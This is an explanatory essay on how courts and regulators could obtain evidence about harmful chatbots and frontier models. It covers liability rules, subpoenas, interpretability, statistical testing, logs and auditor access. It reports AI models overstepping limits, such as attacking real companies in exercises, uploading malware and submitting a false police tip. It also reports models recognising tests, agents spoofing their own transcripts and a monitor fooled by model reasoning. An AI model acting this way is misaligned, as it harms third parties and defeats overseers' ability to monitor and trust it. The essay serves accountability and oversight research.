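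In an invented case, a health chatbot released in 2027 tells a woman in Lyon that a herbal supplement is safe to take with her blood thinner. She ends up in hospital with internal bleeding.

1. She gives the court the conversation and her medical records, which make her claim plausible. The court orders the company to disclose its safety tests.
2. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. It also presumes that the defect caused her injury if bleeding is the kind of harm such a defect typically causes.
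3. If the company complies, suppose the tests show that the chatbot missed 30 of 200 dangerous drug combinations, or 15%, while the previous version missed four, or 2%. Her expert still cannot explain why it gave her the wrong answer.
4. The court can find that technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If she has shown that a defect and a causal link are both likely, it must presume both.
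5. The company now has to disprove one of them. It might produce a blood test showing that she never took the supplement. If it has no such evidence or other defence, she wins without anyone having explained the model's answer.

This is much more useful to her than a right to an explanation, which the company might be unable to give truthfully. But she still needs the test results to show that a defect is likely. The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage, so national courts may set different standards. A company may escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has opted out of this defence.

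Chatbot makers will probably dispute what counts as the product. The directive's introductory text distinguishes software, which the directive covers, from information, such as the contents of an e-book. A company could argue that bad medical advice is only information, much as the defendants in *Garcia* tried to separate the app from its words. That argument seems weak when the software generated the advice for one user, but a court would have to decide.

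### Subpoenas, and a suit to stop development

American regulators can demand evidence without waiting for an injured person to sue. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency reportedly wanted records about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. Such an investigation can cover a company's conduct toward all its users, not mainly the one person at the center of a family's lawsuit. But the agency generally keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case, so injured people may not learn what it finds.

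On 12 November 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models before harm occurs. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings about the danger to humanity.

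The suit faces several obstacles. Private plaintiffs can use this law only if they lost money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits may be able to meet this requirement, since California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can do so by diverting its resources to counter the practice. A harder problem is that California judges can decline to grant orders under this law that would put them in charge of complex economic policy. An order to stop developing advanced models would require a judge to define "advanced", monitor research at five companies and weigh the benefits lost, without limits set by a legislature. The executives' warnings are good evidence that they take the risk seriously, but a judge could not use them to determine how likely a catastrophe is or which models would cause it.

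### Settlements and sealed evidence

A damages claim normally begins after someone has been hurt, but it can still protect other people if the company changes its product. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it planned to improve, including how it blocks content and connects people with emergency services. In November 2025, before the *Garcia* settlement, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Regulators and legislators were also pressing the companies then, so it is impossible to tell how much the lawsuits contributed.

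A settlement gives a family money and spares them a trial, but it can also end the only process that would have made the evidence public. The sub-postmasters settled only after the technical trial, and Fraser still published his findings on Horizon's bugs, which anyone who later sued the Post Office or appealed a conviction could use. The parties in *Garcia* settled before a comparable ruling, so the next family to sue Character Technologies has Conway's legal reasoning but no findings about the app. Their lawyers may have to request the same documents again.

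Judges have some control over this because they decide what stays sealed. Florida law already prohibits court orders that conceal a public hazard, including a product that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. It is less clear how far this law binds a federal court like the one that heard *Garcia*. Any such rule would need an exception for users' private conversations. A company's test results, risk assessments and counts of flagged messages reveal much less about individual users, and they are what other families and courts would most need to see.

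## Frontier models: whether testing can replace inspection

A family suing over a chatbot can argue about age checks and warnings without explaining why the chatbot gave any particular reply. Other cases will be harder to argue this way. For example, if one of the most capable general-purpose models breaks into a stranger's computer, a court may need to know why it did so or how often it would do it again. With earlier software, people answered these questions by reading the code, running tests, searching error logs and questioning experts.

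### Reading the weights

Nathan Adams could find the undisclosed rule in New York's DNA program because somebody had written it in one place in the code. A language model is a file of numerical weights, and a computer produces each word by combining the text so far with those weights, layer after layer. A tendency to agree with a distressed user is spread across a vast number of weights, so a reviewer could read the whole file and still not know whether the model would ever talk someone out of ringing a crisis line.

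Code review remains useful for the ordinary software around the model, such as its filters, permissions and network settings. In 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed several cases in which its models attacked real companies during security exercises. The immediate cause was a wrong setting that left the exercises connected to the internet. An engineer could find that error without examining the model's weights, but the error does not explain why the models went ahead with the attacks.

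Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's weights do. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, though it does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

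*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced one of the translation tools, the natural language autoencoder. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a passage of English. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the English alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the passage has to contain some real information about the activity. But training doesn't directly reward faithful explanations, and a passage can contain enough information for accurate reconstruction while also including false statements.

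This makes the tool useful for finding leads but risky as courtroom evidence. In one of the 2026 cases, it described a model as "building toward a final justification for proceeding with an offensive action". A jury could easily take that as a confession. Anthropic, whose investigators used the tool, warns that it "can confabulate" and treats its output as meaningful mainly when a second tool points to the same idea. Under Daubert, a judge would ask for an error rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how informative the explanations are across many examples, but that doesn't give the probability that a particular sentence about a particular action is wrong.

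Some researchers are more hopeful. Cammarata's working hypothesis, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects some of this work to carry over to the leading companies' models, but notes that outsiders can't tell how much because the companies don't publish their designs. Even if Cammarata is right, a court would need someone to explain how the neurons combined to produce a particular reply.

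### What a clean test result proves

Testing avoids all this, since it needs only inputs and outputs. It worked well on DNA software, which accepts one narrow kind of data, but a chatbot accepts any text. If a model recognises 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10^94 possible messages that are twenty words or fragments long, which is more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A tester can try only a tiny sample of them.

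Suppose an expert runs 10,000 test conversations and finds no dangerous reply. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^10,000. At a rate of 0.03%, that chance is about 5%, the usual cutoff for treating a result as more than luck. The tests are therefore evidence against rates above 0.03%, but they don't rule out lower ones. Dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. If people use the model 100 million times, a rate of 0.03% means 30,000 failures. The expert's results are consistent with that many failures or with none. To lower the limit to one in a million, the expert would need three million tests without a failure.

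The calculation is also a best case, because it assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use and that whoever marks them catches every failure. If the marker misses half the failures, the limit doubles. Random sampling also yields few examples of rare situations. If one conversation in 1,000 involves someone at risk of suicide, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about ten. Even if the system passes all ten, its failure rate could still be as high as about 26% in the conversations that matter most to a bereaved family. An expert can fix this by testing such conversations on purpose, but then has to decide what a realistic one looks like.

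The same input can also produce different outputs. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. One of Anthropic's internal research models stopped an attack when it identified its target as real. When investigators reran the model from that point, it stopped only about one time in twenty. A court with only the original record would have greatly overestimated how likely the model was to stop.

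The expert may also test a different version from the one in dispute, because a model can change while keeping the same name, sometimes by accident. In a notice reproduced in Willison (2025), Anthropic told customers that a bug had affected the quality of some replies from two of its models between 26 August and 5 September 2025. An expert who ran tests in October would have missed that bug, and one who ran them while it was active might have attributed its effects to the model itself.

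Testing works best when the expert has the right version of the model and a record of what happened. In one of the 2026 cases, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target in its exercise. Anthropic's investigators replayed the transcript with and without small changes. Without changes, the model went on to access the company's system about 69% of the time. When they added a banner to the company's site saying access was not permitted, the figure fell to about 23%, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. Such evidence is directly relevant to a claim of defective design, and experts can obtain it without interpreting the model's weights. The replays are imperfect, because another model simulated the responses of the outside systems and the model under test had already started to go wrong.

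### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars did, but without anyone intending it. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, it withheld full results from one set of safety tests because the model had often remarked that it was being tested. In the release document, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it did not trust the model's behaviour in those tests to represent what it would do in a real situation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated.

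This undermines the rule of three, because 10,000 conversations that the model treats as tests are not a sample of ordinary use. A model can also mistake real use for a test. In Anthropic's worst case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code that programmers install. When the company later recreated the situation in an actual simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% means for real systems. Bad behaviour in a test is still worth a court's attention, but the company's lawyers will argue that the model would have behaved differently if it had known the harm was real.

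Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of any of this. The company had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. It has since added one, which tests for the failure it now knows about.

### Logs that only the company can search

The Horizon error logs showed what had gone wrong in real branches, and an AI company's transcripts can show what went wrong when its model was used. They record what the model received, what it wrote and, often, the reasoning it wrote out before acting (its chain of thought). But an outsider may not know that there are any relevant transcripts to ask for.

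On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), it wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and said it had seen someone who matched a description. It left the name and contact fields blank. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it in the site's records only after that.

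Without that call, a court would probably have learned nothing. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives might have spent weeks looking for a witness who did not exist, or a defence lawyer might have used the tip to suggest another suspect. The site's records might have led to an address at a data centre, but the message itself gave no sign that a machine had written it.

The attacks on companies left more traces. Fifteen outside systems installed the malicious package from PyPI before it was removed, within an hour, and Mythos 5 used a password leaked by one of those systems to enter a security firm's database. Opus 4.7 downloaded users' email addresses from its target and deleted an account. The victims could have discovered the break-ins, but a court can order disclosure only from an identified party, and the best evidence of who was responsible was in Anthropic's files.

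Anthropic also missed an incident at first. It searched about 141,000 transcripts before disclosing three incidents on 30 July. In August, while gathering material for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, it found transcripts that the search had missed, and these included a fourth incident, from January. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The company deserves credit for continuing to look and publishing the result. But it found the January incident because outsiders were about to examine its records, and in the final search an automated filter selected 9.2 million transcripts for review and a Claude model did most of the reading.

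The October disclosure is harder to check. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four types, including submitting sensitive forms and getting around paywalls and access tokens. It calls their impact "minimal" but does not name the organisations involved, partly because they asked Anthropic not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are fair reasons to keep the names out of a public report. A judge could see the names under seal, but only if somebody brought a case.

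A log can also be misleading. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, itself a language model, over the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

In July, AI agents running a security test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports METR's finding that the agents researched how to "spoof, edit, or delete their own transcripts". About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful spoofing. All of it was minor, but METR could not rule out better attempts that it had missed. Horizon's records were open to the same doubt, because Fujitsu could change branch accounts unnoticed. A court should therefore ask whether the company kept the transcripts somewhere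 the model could not reach.

### Questioning the model

An investigator can return a model to any earlier point in a transcript and question it there, which a lawyer cannot do with a human witness. Anthropic did this by cutting a transcript short, inserting a question and collecting many answers. When asked whether it had permission to access the real company's system, Opus 4.7 answered yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company, it answered every time that it did not have permission.

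This resembles a successful cross-examination and gives some support to Roth's view that a machine can sometimes be a source whose credibility the other side tests. But the answers depended heavily on the questions. "What's going on?" often produced a different answer than "Are you connected to the real internet?" Mythos 5's answers acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the question included a statement that the answer was private, and 13% of the time when it did not. A lawyer who could choose the wording could probably get a useful quotation for either side, so a court would need to see every question asked and how often each answer came up.

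The answers also may not describe the cause of the original action. In July, Anthropic said that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that view, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said. An honest expert testifying in August would have given the court the July explanation.

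### Who has both access and independence

The people who know most about a frontier model work for the company that made it. They can run any test, but a court would treat their evidence with the caution that Gareth Jenkins's evidence for Horizon deserved. Academics are more independent, but they usually have only the access that a paying customer has. They could not build a natural language autoencoder for Claude, for example, because building one starts with copies of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and some trained tools, but these are for open models.

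Groups like METR fall between these two, and their access depends on what the company agrees to. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. Henry notes that METR's 91-page report never mentions interpretability, though he accepts that current tools may not have worked on an episode that long. Anthropic's agreement with METR allows more access. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. Such an agreement helps a court only if METR is later allowed to testify about what it saw, and confidentiality terms kept Adams from testifying freely in the DNA cases.

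A judge could appoint a neutral expert and order the company to provide the same access, but the expert would be working in a field without settled methods. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. They most trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience with these, although both depend on the model reporting its reasons accurately. They also relied on language models to classify much of the output and could not check all of it by hand. A judge applying Rule 702 could reasonably admit the replay experiments, which make controlled comparisons, and exclude an opinion about what the model "really" believed.

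### Access, safe harbours and reporting duties

Proposals to widen the pool of experts go back several years. Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to examine a model's internals and documentation as well as its replies, because they can then search for failures much more efficiently. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a newer idea in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the "embedded evaluator", an outsider who works inside the company. An embedded evaluator would see problems as they happened, but might find it harder to stay independent after working alongside the staff for a year.

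Companies' terms of use often forbid the kind of probing that finds faults, so outside researchers who do it risk a lawsuit or a closed account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. No general American law provides such protection. The main objection is that a criminal could claim to be doing research. That risk justifies checking researchers' conduct and methods, but it is a weak reason to let the company under examination decide alone who qualifies.

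The European Union has gone furthest on access. Under its AI Act, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, document serious incidents and report those incidents to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. An injured person cannot use these powers directly, but the experts' evaluation could later become useful evidence.

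Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them, and to warn an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it would not cover a false tip that ended up in a spam folder. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a company that searches its logs less will have fewer incidents to report. A draft federal bill from Anthropic, leaked in October, would have overridden a good deal of state law, according to Mowshowitz.

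Record-keeping duties would help with this if companies had to keep the records long enough. The AI Act will require companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, a duty now postponed to December 2027. Anthropic found its January incident in August, by which time a company that deleted its test transcripts after six months would no longer have had the transcripts of the incident.

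Companies object to wider access on grounds of cost, security and secrecy. Cost is a serious objection for small developers, but much less so for companies that can already search 481 million transcripts. Security is the strongest objection, since anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards. But experts can have access to a model without possessing a copy. They can work on the company's premises or send their tests to be run there, as the authors' representatives did when they examined OpenAI's training data. Trade secrets deserve some protection, which judges can already provide through protective orders.

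The cheapest measure would be to keep an exact copy of any model involved in a serious incident, along with its settings and transcripts. Storing a model costs little compared with training it. The copy would need good security, but without a copy nobody can rerun the events, whatever access a court later orders.
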